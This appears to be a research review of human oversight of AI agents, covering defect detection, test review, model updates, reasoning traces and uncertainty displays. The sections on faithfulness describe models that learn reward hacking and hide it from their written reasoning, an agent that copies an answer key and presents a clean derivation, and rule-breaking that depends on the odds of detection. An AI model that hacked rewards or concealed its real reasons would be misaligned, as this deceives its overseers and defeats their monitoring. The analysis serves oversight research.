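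Nine of the 12 people who had the silent defect in this task fixed it, but only one of 12 did in the hardest task. The code in that task was supposed to merge classes that overlapped in the same room. It also merged back-to-back classes, such as one from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11, because one comparison used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". People spent longer on the hardest task than on billing (8.7 minutes compared with 6.1), so they weren't simply rushing. Because the results varied so much between tasks, the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose.

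### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each person's checking got. Their counts account for all 43 misses:

| How far the person got | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the mandatory checks | 6 |
| Added a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
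| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

Two-thirds of the misses are in the first two rows. Telling these people to check more would probably not have helped much, because most of them had already done extra checks. They needed to work out what could be wrong with this particular code. Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

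After people saw their first results, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they aimed the checks better and interpreted the results better. When they had produced evidence of a defect, they recognised the defect in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. More suspicion alone couldn't have produced the rise in fixes, because a defect counted as fixed only if the person found and repaired it. The paper doesn't report how often people "repaired" correct code, which we would also need to know to calculate their sensitivity (d′).

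Everyone received the feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice instead. One participant also took the results as a hint that the tasks contained traps, which is useful in an experiment but may not carry over to ordinary work. Average confidence on these tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that alertness may fade after a single success, but they call the evidence preliminary because the two groups had only 12 and six people.

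When the silent defect came before that round's visible failure, people fixed it 39% of the time. If alertness had simply worn off, the group with a correct task between the failure and the defect should have fixed about as many. They fixed far fewer, so chance or something particular to those six people probably explains part of the gap.

### How developers say they oversee agents

The experiment used short tasks with planted defects, and at least one participant put in less effort because the stakes seemed low. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, looked at real work by interviewing 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most were very experienced, and 12 worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The interviews show what these developers say they do, which may differ from what an observer would see. They described four kinds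 of oversight work:

| Kind of work | When it happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Before giving the agent a task | Writing standing instructions; listing things the agent must never delete |
| Co-planning | Before the agent starts work | Drafting a plan together; splitting the work into small pieces that are easy to test |
| Real-time monitoring | While the agent works | Looking at the action log; pausing the agent |
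| Post hoc review | After the agent finishes | Reading the changed code; running tests |

The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. People can interrupt an agent without watching it steadily, so this need not conflict with the finding that experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often. Some developers in the interviews noticed problems from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

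Reviewing finished code came up most often. It was hard partly because the developers hadn't written the code, so they understood it less well. When they asked the agent to fix something, it might change other parts of the code, so they had to review everything again. They coped by skimming the output, assuming that the agent had followed its plan, trusting it in areas they didn't know well, and treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

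One developer said test results were easier to review than code. Another suggested that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as a black box and let the AI rewrite it whenever the requirements changed. By contrast, one developer read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system.

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, since agents produce more code than anyone can read closely, and good tests catch many errors. But a pass looks the same whether the tests are thorough or thin. In the experiment, correct code and silently defective code both passed, so a pass could make people more willing to accept the code without helping them tell whether it was correct.

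### Reviewing the tests instead of the code

The black-box approach works only if people can tell good tests from bad ones. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a statement that should always be true of a program's output, and the program reports an error if it isn't. The programmers saw short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model, and judged whether the assertion was correct.

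They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6 and shows a bias towards accepting assertions. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds.

One function returned the values that two lists had in common, listing each value once. The incorrect assertion required the result to keep duplicates from the first list, so the result for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] had to be [1, 1] instead of [1]. Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion noticed the mistake. Trying an example like this would have exposed it, but the ten people in a follow-up think-aloud study mostly used such examples to confirm a suspicion they already had.

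Explanations didn't help overall. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, people were more confident than with no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99) but no more accurate.

In this study, an incorrect assertion was one that would reject some correct output. In practice, it might cause a false alarm or lead an agent to change working code to satisfy it. Silent defects are more likely to get through when an assertion is correct but incomplete. Participants also rated completeness, but for correct assertions their ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with how many bugs the assertion could catch. Kaufman and colleagues take this as a sign that people can distinguish stronger assertions from weaker ones, but the correlation is too weak to be much help in deciding whether to skip reading the code.

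Passing tests can also count as evidence of success in statistics about coding agents' performance. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. It counted a session as a "verified success" if a model judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's confirmation. A session that ended with a silent defect could meet this standard.

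By the same measure, 15% of sessions succeeded when the user seemed to be a novice in the subject of the task, compared with 28% to 33% when they had at least intermediate knowledge. One of Anthropic's examples of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but knows which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow. Such an accountant might think to test a refund even if they couldn't read the code.

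### Learning where a system fails

Nobody can test everything, so an overseer needs a good enough mental model of the system to predict where it is likely to make errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies how people learn to do this. In the paper, a system's "error boundary" separates the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong. People form their own boundary between the cases where they trust the system and the cases where they don't. Where the two boundaries differ, people over-rely or under-rely on the system.

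The researchers built a game in which players decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI system called Marvin suggested an answer. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16. Players could also press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The labels were random, so players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. To make money, they had to learn when Marvin was wrong.

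For one player, Marvin was wrong about all small circles. The player lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those. Then the player lost money on small blue circles, learned to override those too, and later made a mistake on a red one again. The player took about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter.

Simple error boundaries were easier to learn. Players also improved when Marvin was wrong about most but not all objects in one group, as long as it was right about everything else. When it also made occasional mistakes outside that group, only about half the players chose the best action, and they barely improved. Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless responses, so people in general may learn more slowly than these results suggest.

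Coding agents probably resemble the hardest version of the game, because an agent can fail at a task on one attempt and succeed on the next. Their users also get less feedback than the game's players, who saw the result of every choice. A developer who misses a silent defect sees only passing tests and may conclude that the agent is good at that kind of work. Because developers learn mainly from the failures they notice, their mental models of the agent are likely to leave out the ones that tests miss.

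### When a better model makes the team worse

Even an accurate mental model can go out of date when the system changes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used the same game to study updates. Halfway through 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update was compatible, meaning that it only removed errors. If Marvin had been wrong about all blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For other players, the update was incompatible, meaning that Marvin made new errors on objects it used to get right.

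Players who got the compatible update did better than players who got no update. Those who got the incompatible update did worse than players who got no update, even though the updated Marvin was more accurate, because they had to learn a new error boundary.

The payoffs help explain why. The table shows average earnings per object, in cents, for three simplified players, assuming that after the incompatible update Marvin makes errors only on objects it used to get right.

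| What the player does | Before the update | After a compatible update | After an incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Relies on perfect knowledge of the old errors | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Has learned the new errors perfectly | – | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The player who accepts everything benefits from either update, but after the incompatible update, the player who knew Marvin's old weaknesses loses almost all their earnings until they learn the new ones. A developer who relies entirely on passing tests may therefore lose little when an agent changes, while a careful reviewer could miss errors they would previously have caught.

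Bansal and colleagues also tested how often ordinary retraining breaks things that used to work. They trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, to predict outcomes such as whether a hospital patient would die. The new versions were more accurate, but kept only 40% to 76% of the old versions' right answers. The researchers suggested changing what training tries to minimise, from the usual loss L to

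L + λ × D

where D is an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. Up to a point, this made updates more compatible at little cost in accuracy.

### New releases and old mental models

More recent language models also lose some abilities when developers update them. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared older and newer versions of small open-weight models. In the five main comparisons, the newer version was more accurate on average. But on a set of short Python problems, each newer version failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that its predecessor had solved. The older model's confidence only weakly predicted which problems these would be, so users can't assume that new errors will appear only where the older model had low confidence. Large commercial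 models may behave differently.

Model updates can also change behavior the user never asked for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) examined versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance got worse in 22.9% of cases after an update. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt left unstated than for stated ones. For example, one GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce easy-to-skim text. A user who never had to ask the old version for this may not think to check for it in the new one.

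A developer who hears about a bug weeks after the agent wrote it might not work out the agent's weak points before the next release changes them. The player in Marvin's game needed about 45 rounds of immediate feedback to learn one simple rule, and two of the updates that Sheng and Lu studied came only three months after the previous version.

People may check less after a new release. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) warns that users may defer to a system because they assume the latest version must be better. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) studied the chat logs of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and concluded that a new model may also prompt people to start exploring again. But it measured how varied their wording was, which doesn't show whether they discovered where the new model failed.

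Users could look for changes more directly by rerunning old tasks whose correct results they know. For a coding agent, these should include tasks it used to get right, because an incompatible update can introduce errors where users have stopped checking.

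## Showing people a model's reasoning

A developer who can't test every requirement might look instead at how the agent arrived at its code. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and many products show users some version of it. This text is about why an answer should be right, whereas an action trace records what an agent did. Reading the reasoning could help people spot a bad answer. But step-by-step reasoning also looks convincing, so it might only make them accept more answers.

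### Traces, summaries and explanations

What looks like a model's reasoning on the screen may have come about in different ways:

| Text | How it comes about | Where people see it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The model writes it while working towards the answer | DeepSeek R1; developers' interfaces for Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 |
| Reasoning summary | A model condenses the trace | Products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic |
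| Post-hoc explanation | A model writes it after the answer, to justify it | Any chatbot that a user asks to explain its answer |

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the actual trace, only what seems to be a summary. The developers' interfaces in the first row come from *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* by Conklin and North (2026). Conklin and North also mention the risk that, with wider access, outsiders could steal a company's proprietary traces.

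A summary of a model's reasoning can leave out doubts and proofs as well as repetition. In one of Palod and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek R1 solves an integral correctly. In the trace, the model applies a shortcut for symmetrical integrals, then writes, "But wait: Is that property always valid?" It proves the rule before going on. The summary gives the rule without the doubt or the proof. The omission did no harm here because the rule was valid, but a reader looking for the weak point in a wrong answer would want to see where such doubts appeared in the trace.

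### An experiment with hard science problems

Palod and colleagues tested how these texts affect people's judgment. They recruited high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged an AI's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

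Each of the five conditions had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups saw the answer with either DeepSeek R1's trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against the answer.

The paper reports accuracy, the share of judgments that were correct, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half the answers were right, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. With the trace, accuracy was 60.4% and recall 76.0%, so people rejected 2 × 60.4 − 76.0 = 44.8% of the wrong answers and accepted the other 55.2%. The same calculation gives the rest of this table. (The paper also lists acceptance rates directly, and they differ from these by less than two percentage points.)

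| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Explanation for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 | −0.2 |

### Did the traces only persuade?

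Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures for traces don't support this. People who saw the trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, but just 2 points more of the wrong ones. If the trace had only made people more willing to accept answers, without improving their ability to tell right from wrong (d′ staying at 0.2), a group that accepted 76% of the right answers would have accepted about 70% of the wrong ones.

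People who saw the trace and people who saw arguments for and against the answer were both correct 60.4% of the time. The main difference was that trace readers were more inclined to accept answers. This matters when accepting a wrong answer is much more harmful than rejecting a right one. If it is ten times as harmful, showing the trace results in about 575 units of harm per 200 answers, the same as showing the answer alone, while showing the arguments for and against reduces the total to about 500.

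The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Palod and colleagues write in the introduction that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But in their results, false trust was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% with the one-sided explanation, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with the two-sided arguments. They acknowledge this in a footnote, and suggest that people with limited knowledge had nothing else to base their judgment on. That explanation seems right, but it implies that the traces and explanations gave people something useful.

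The results also depended on whether participants thought they could solve the problem, which they reported before each answer. On problems they said they couldn't solve, they were correct 58.9% of the time with the trace, 56.7% with the two-sided arguments and 46.7% with the answer alone. On problems they said they might solve with more time, they were correct slightly more often with the two-sided arguments (64.0%) than with the trace (61.7%), and much less often with the summary (51.8%).

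With 25 people per condition, many of these differences could be due to chance, and the main text reports no significance tests. The gap between accepting 53% and 47% of the wrong answers is about six judgments out of a hundred. The trace's effect on acceptance of right answers is more convincing, but it is one of many possible comparisons, and each person made eight judgments, which may not be independent. The experiment is too small to show that two-sided arguments work better than traces.

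### Asking for arguments against an answer

Two-sided arguments are still worth testing further, because they were the only condition in which people both accepted more right answers and rejected noticeably more wrong ones. The overall acceptance rate was 57.3%, the same as with the answer alone, so the arguments didn't simply make people suspicious.

The quality of the objections may limit how much they help. The researchers had a language model write reasons why each answer might be correct and why it might be incorrect, so it had to object even to right answers. For the integral, its objections were mostly mistakes that someone could have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half. None applied to the AI's answer. A reader who knows little calculus can't easily tell such an objection from a valid one.

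People who know the subject may not need the objections. When participants said they knew the answer immediately, they were correct 80.0% of the time with the AI's answer alone and 61.5% with arguments for and against. Reading the objections may have led some people to abandon a correct view, but these two figures probably rest on few judgments, because the researchers had chosen people who mostly couldn't solve the problems.

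### When people found the reasoning helpful

After judging each answer, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached it. The published percentages make it possible to work out the counts for the people who saw traces:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace rated helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 | 0.2 |
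| Trace rated unhelpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 | 0.8 |

People accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong, when they found the trace helpful. Otherwise they were more selective and much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They found the trace helpful for 62 of the 100 right answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones, so the rating was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Palod and colleagues' claim about persuasion fits traces that people found helpful much better than traces in general.

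This may be because people treated a confusing trace as a warning. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. But participants gave their ratings after deciding whether the answer was correct, so some may have called the trace unhelpful because they had just rejected the answer.

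The one-sided explanations did best in these ratings, with people saying they helped in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the traces. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote these explanations. It received only the problem and R1's answer, and was told to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was. Its explanations therefore contained no information about how R1 had reached the answer, even though people thought they understood this.

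### Errors that readers miss

People who check a trace for mistakes will find some mistakes more easily than others. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 online workers. Each worker saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI's judgment of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, along with the AI's reasoning. In most of the examples, the researchers had planted one error in reasoning that was originally sound. They asked each worker whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

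| Planted error | People who reported an error | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | – |
| Omission: the reasoning skips an important premise or step | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Contradiction: one part conflicts with another | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Invented detail: something that isn't in the picture or description | 66.3% | 1.4 |

Each d′ value measures how well people distinguished one kind of error from the sound reasoning. The question prompted people to look for errors, so casual readers would probably notice fewer.

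Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences and an invented detail by looking at the picture, but to notice an omission they have to know what should have been there. Omissions also lowered people's trust only slightly, to an average of 2.86 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.23 for sound reasoning and 2.33 for contradictions. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common error in the unedited reasoning of six models, and that AI models asked to find the planted errors also had the most trouble with omissions. So having a second model check the reasoning may not catch the omissions that people miss.

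The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning, which was confident (with phrases such as "without doubt"), hedged (with words like "might") or neutral. Compared with a neutral tone, a confident one cut the odds that someone would report an error by about 39%. If 66% of readers would report an error in neutral reasoning, about 54% would report it in confident reasoning. Agreement with the AI's judgment and trust in it hardly changed.

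Park and colleagues conclude that confidence suppresses scrutiny, but "suppresses complaints" may be more accurate, because the estimate combines reasoning with and without planted errors. People may have become worse at finding errors, or just slower to say that something was wrong.

They also found that people who agreed with the AI's judgment reported fewer errors, and suggest this happens because people stop examining the reasoning once they like the conclusion. That is plausible, but the correlation was modest (−0.29), and careful reading would also produce a negative correlation, since noticing an error is a good reason to agree less.

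### Tools for checking long traces

Reasoning traces for difficult problems can run to more than a hundred steps, including false starts and corrections. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to find the errors in one. The users found it too long and repetitive, and several couldn't connect the conclusions to their premises. Some resorted to searching the web to check individual claims.

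Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag, a tool that checks a model's reasoning trace for errors. It splits the trace into sentences, picks out the ones that make a checkable claim, and works out which earlier steps each one depends on. It then checks factual claims against web searches and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. A diagram shows where the suspected errors are and which later steps depend on them.

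In one of the paper's examples, a model is asked how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. In its trace, the model gives the launch year as 1992 and subtracts it from 2025. The subtraction follows from the premise, so someone who checked only the logic would find nothing wrong. A web search would show that the telescope was launched in 1990.

ReasonDiag also flags a claim when it finds conflicting sources or none at all. This catches more errors but raises more false alarms, and the user has to check the evidence behind each flag. Based on two case studies and interviews with 16 people, Chen and colleagues report that the tool helped people understand traces and locate faulty steps. Interviews can show whether a tool is usable, but not whether people accept fewer wrong answers when they use it.

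Easier reading doesn't guarantee better decisions. Conklin and North cite a study in which highlighting parts of a trace helped people recognise right answers but also made wrong ones more persuasive. Their own prototype links each part of a conversation to the reasoning behind it. They propose drawing attention to a step according to

priority = uncertainty × consequence

where the consequence depends on how much later reasoning rests on that step. The guessed ticket price in the aquarium task would score high on both, because the agent had no source for it and the final answer depended on it. Conklin and North describe the formula as an untested hypothesis, partly because software has to infer which steps depend on which. They plan to compare their workspace with ordinary chat and with raw reasoning, using both correct and incorrect advice, and to report how often people accept the incorrect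 advice and reject the correct advice.

### Whether the reasoning is faithful

An overseer may also read a trace to find out why a model did something. This requires a faithful trace, meaning one that reflects what produced the answer. Safety researchers value written reasoning because it lets them check a model for unwanted behaviour, but Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warns that they can't assume the text is complete.

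Suppose an agent copies a test answer from an answer key it found in a folder, then produces a trace that derives the same answer from first principles. Every step of the derivation could be correct, so ReasonDiag would have nothing to flag, and a reader who checked the mathematics would rightly conclude that the answer was correct. But the trace would leave out what the overseer most needed to know, which is that the agent copied the answer. Readers in Park and colleagues' experiment were worst at noticing omissions, and here nothing in the trace would show the reader that anything was missing.

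Faithful reasoning can mislead people too. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule pays on average if

gain from breaking the rule > chance of detection × penalty

Baum argues that training on such rewards can favour motivated reasoning, in which the model argues towards a convenient conclusion, even if the reward doesn't evaluate the reasoning. For example, a model might construct a bad argument that a rule doesn't apply to its case. If that argument led to the action, the trace is faithful, but the overseer still has to recognise that the argument is bad.

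### What happened when training penalised the reasoning

Training can also make reasoning less faithful. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

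More detail appears in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. The 61% is a fall in how often the reasoning used terms related to hacking. Over the same period, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If those signs are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training, the figures work out like this:

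| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the reasoning mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks the reasoning didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. Hacking terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, so an overseer who tracked only those terms would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. By this estimate, the number of hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell by only about 10%. The terms may have fallen more because the model described each hack in fewer words, or stopped discussing hacks that it considered but didn't carry out.

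In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why it stopped mentioning them in the other run. Both runs were small experiments, and Google says the run with the penalty was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a larger run.

Google gives this result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy may not be enough to keep reasoning faithful. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, describes toy experiments that penalised only the final output. Models that lost reward for mentioning in their answers that they had cheated also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning.

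Even a penalty unrelated to cheating can lead a model to leave its cheating out of its reasoning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute trained models with a common penalty that discourages them from drifting too far from their original behaviour. The models learned to cheat, but their reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem. Perhaps the original model usually described honest problem-solving, so continuing to do so was the easiest way to avoid the penalty.

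### Reasoning that reads well

Developers have commercial reasons to make reasoning pleasant to read, because users want to feel that they understand an answer. The easiest ways to do this all risk weakening oversight. A more confident tone makes readers less likely to report errors. Cutting the false starts removes signs of where the model had trouble. Training the model to write more presentable reasoning, by rewarding text that raters like, subjects the trace to the same kind of pressure that produced silent hacks at Google.

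One way to avoid that last problem is to leave the trace alone and write a separate version for users. Companies that show only summaries can already do this, and they could keep the full trace for monitoring. The summarising model would need different instructions from those in Palod and colleagues' experiment, which told it to be concise and clear and to highlight "key events and outcomes". Those instructions give it little reason to include a doubt that the reasoning model later settled. A summary would help overseers more if it listed the doubts the reasoning model left open, the claims it never checked and any rule it considered breaking.

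Conklin and North recommend a similar design, in which a summary keeps unresolved disagreements, records how many steps it has condensed and links back to the original text. A reader could then go straight from "the model was unsure about this price" to the passage where it guessed. This design would not reveal a shortcut that is missing from the trace. To find one, an overseer has to check what the model did, for instance whether it opened the answer key.

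## Showing people how uncertain a model is

Few people have time to search a long reasoning trace for the places where the model was uncertain. A product can instead show the uncertainty next to the answer, as a percentage, a coloured highlight or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". A confidence estimate for each answer could help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but only if it tends to be lower for the wrong ones and people understand it well enough to act on it. In recent experiments, showing uncertainty changed how people felt about answers, and sometimes how much they checked them, but did not reliably improve their decisions.

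### Three ways to estimate uncertainty

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) sorts the uncertainty methods for language models into three groups: token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers.

Token probabilities come from the way a model writes. It produces one token at a time (a word or part of a word), after calculating a probability for every token that could come next. If the token it writes had a low probability, it could easily have written something else. To score a whole word, Villavicencio and colleagues average the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities and calculate

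uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

A word made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets an uncertainty score of 0.29, which is one minus the geometric mean of the probabilities. These scores take almost no extra computation, but they combine uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. If "usually", "normally" and "typically" would all fit a sentence, each has a fairly low probability, even when the claim is certain.

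Stated confidence is a simpler method in which the developer asks the model to add a figure, such as 85%, to its answer. This works with any model, and the figure describes confidence in the claim rather than in its wording. But the model generates the figure in the same way as the rest of its text, and the figure is often too high.

Software can measure agreement by asking the model the same question several times and grouping the answers by meaning. If seven out of ten answers give a dose of 100 mg, agreement on that dose is 70%. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and the method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, because agreement is then high on a wrong answer.

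### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ w × |accuracy − confidence|

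Here w is the group's share of all the answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, like the AI system in the first section, and attaches one of three confidence levels to each answer:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 10 points |
| 75% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 5 points |
| 55% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 8 percentage points. The scores are not much help in finding the errors, even though an ECE of 8 points may sound respectable. Nine of the 20 wrong answers have a confidence of 95%. Someone who accepted only the answers with 95% confidence would have a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.5, well below the 1.1 of the overseer in the first section, who had no scores.

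If the developer corrected the labels to 85%, 80% and 50%, the ECE would fall to zero, but the same nine errors would still be in the top group. A model that gave every answer 80% would also be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help the user find the 20 wrong answers. A model that gave every right answer 60% and every wrong one 40% would have a high ECE of 40 points, yet a user who noticed the pattern could identify every wrong answer. Calibration matters when someone has to decide whether an answer is reliable enough for a given purpose, but to find the wrong answers they need scores that differ between right and wrong ones.

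### How doubt adds up over many steps

An agent's user usually cares about the whole task, which may depend on dozens of steps. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

A display could show a 98% chance of being right beside every step of a 20-step task, yet if errors are independent, the task has a one in three chance of containing at least one. With 100 steps, that chance rises to 87%.

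Small calibration errors also compound over many steps. If an agent states 98% confidence in each of 20 steps but is right 95% of the time, the chance that it gets all 20 right is 36%, which is 31 points lower than its stated confidence implies.

The steps in a real task are rarely independent. One misunderstanding can spoil several steps, so errors cluster and more tasks have no errors at all. If each step has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is between 60% and 98%, depending on how the errors are related. An agent may also notice and repair an early mistake, and some mistakes don't affect the result. The calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows why a user shouldn't take high scores on the individual steps as a high score for the whole task.

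### Scores for answers, steps and words

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it matters which part of an answer the estimate covers. They recruited 192 people who did not work in medicine, nearly all graduates, to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with an AI's help. The AI answered four questions correctly and four incorrectly. People could open the links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

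A quarter of the participants saw no estimate of uncertainty. The others saw one of these displays:

- for the whole answer, a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty
- for reasoning steps, a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score
- for words, red shading that grew darker as the token probabilities fell

The sensitivity and response bias in this table follow from the paper's estimates of how often people agreed with right and wrong answers.

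| | No estimate | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Agreed when it was right | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
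| Final answers that were correct | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading individual words mainly made people more inclined to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement rose by about six percentage points in each case. This may be because most words in an answer have little or no shading, which could make the whole answer look safe. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others dismissed it as "visual noise".

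The score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers but didn't significantly change how often they agreed with the AI. Of the four groups, this one was the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones, but that could be chance, since the study found no significant difference between displays on this measure.

The diagram of reasoning steps reduced checking most clearly. People who saw it searched the web for 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no estimate, and the rate of link clicks fell from 56% to 32%. One of the paper's confidence intervals for link clicks extends above 100%, so those figures may be average numbers of clicks, but the reduction fits what people reported about their sources. Villavicencio and colleagues warn that people may treat such a diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere.

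The diagram may still have helped people skip some unnecessary searches. Those who saw it searched the web about twice as often when the AI was wrong (34%) as when it was right (16%), and they ended up about as accurate as people who checked more. But they took no less time overall, and they agreed with half of the AI's wrong answers.

More checking might not have helped much, because the questions were hard for people without medical training. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident in the results, but got only half the answers right, no better than guessing.

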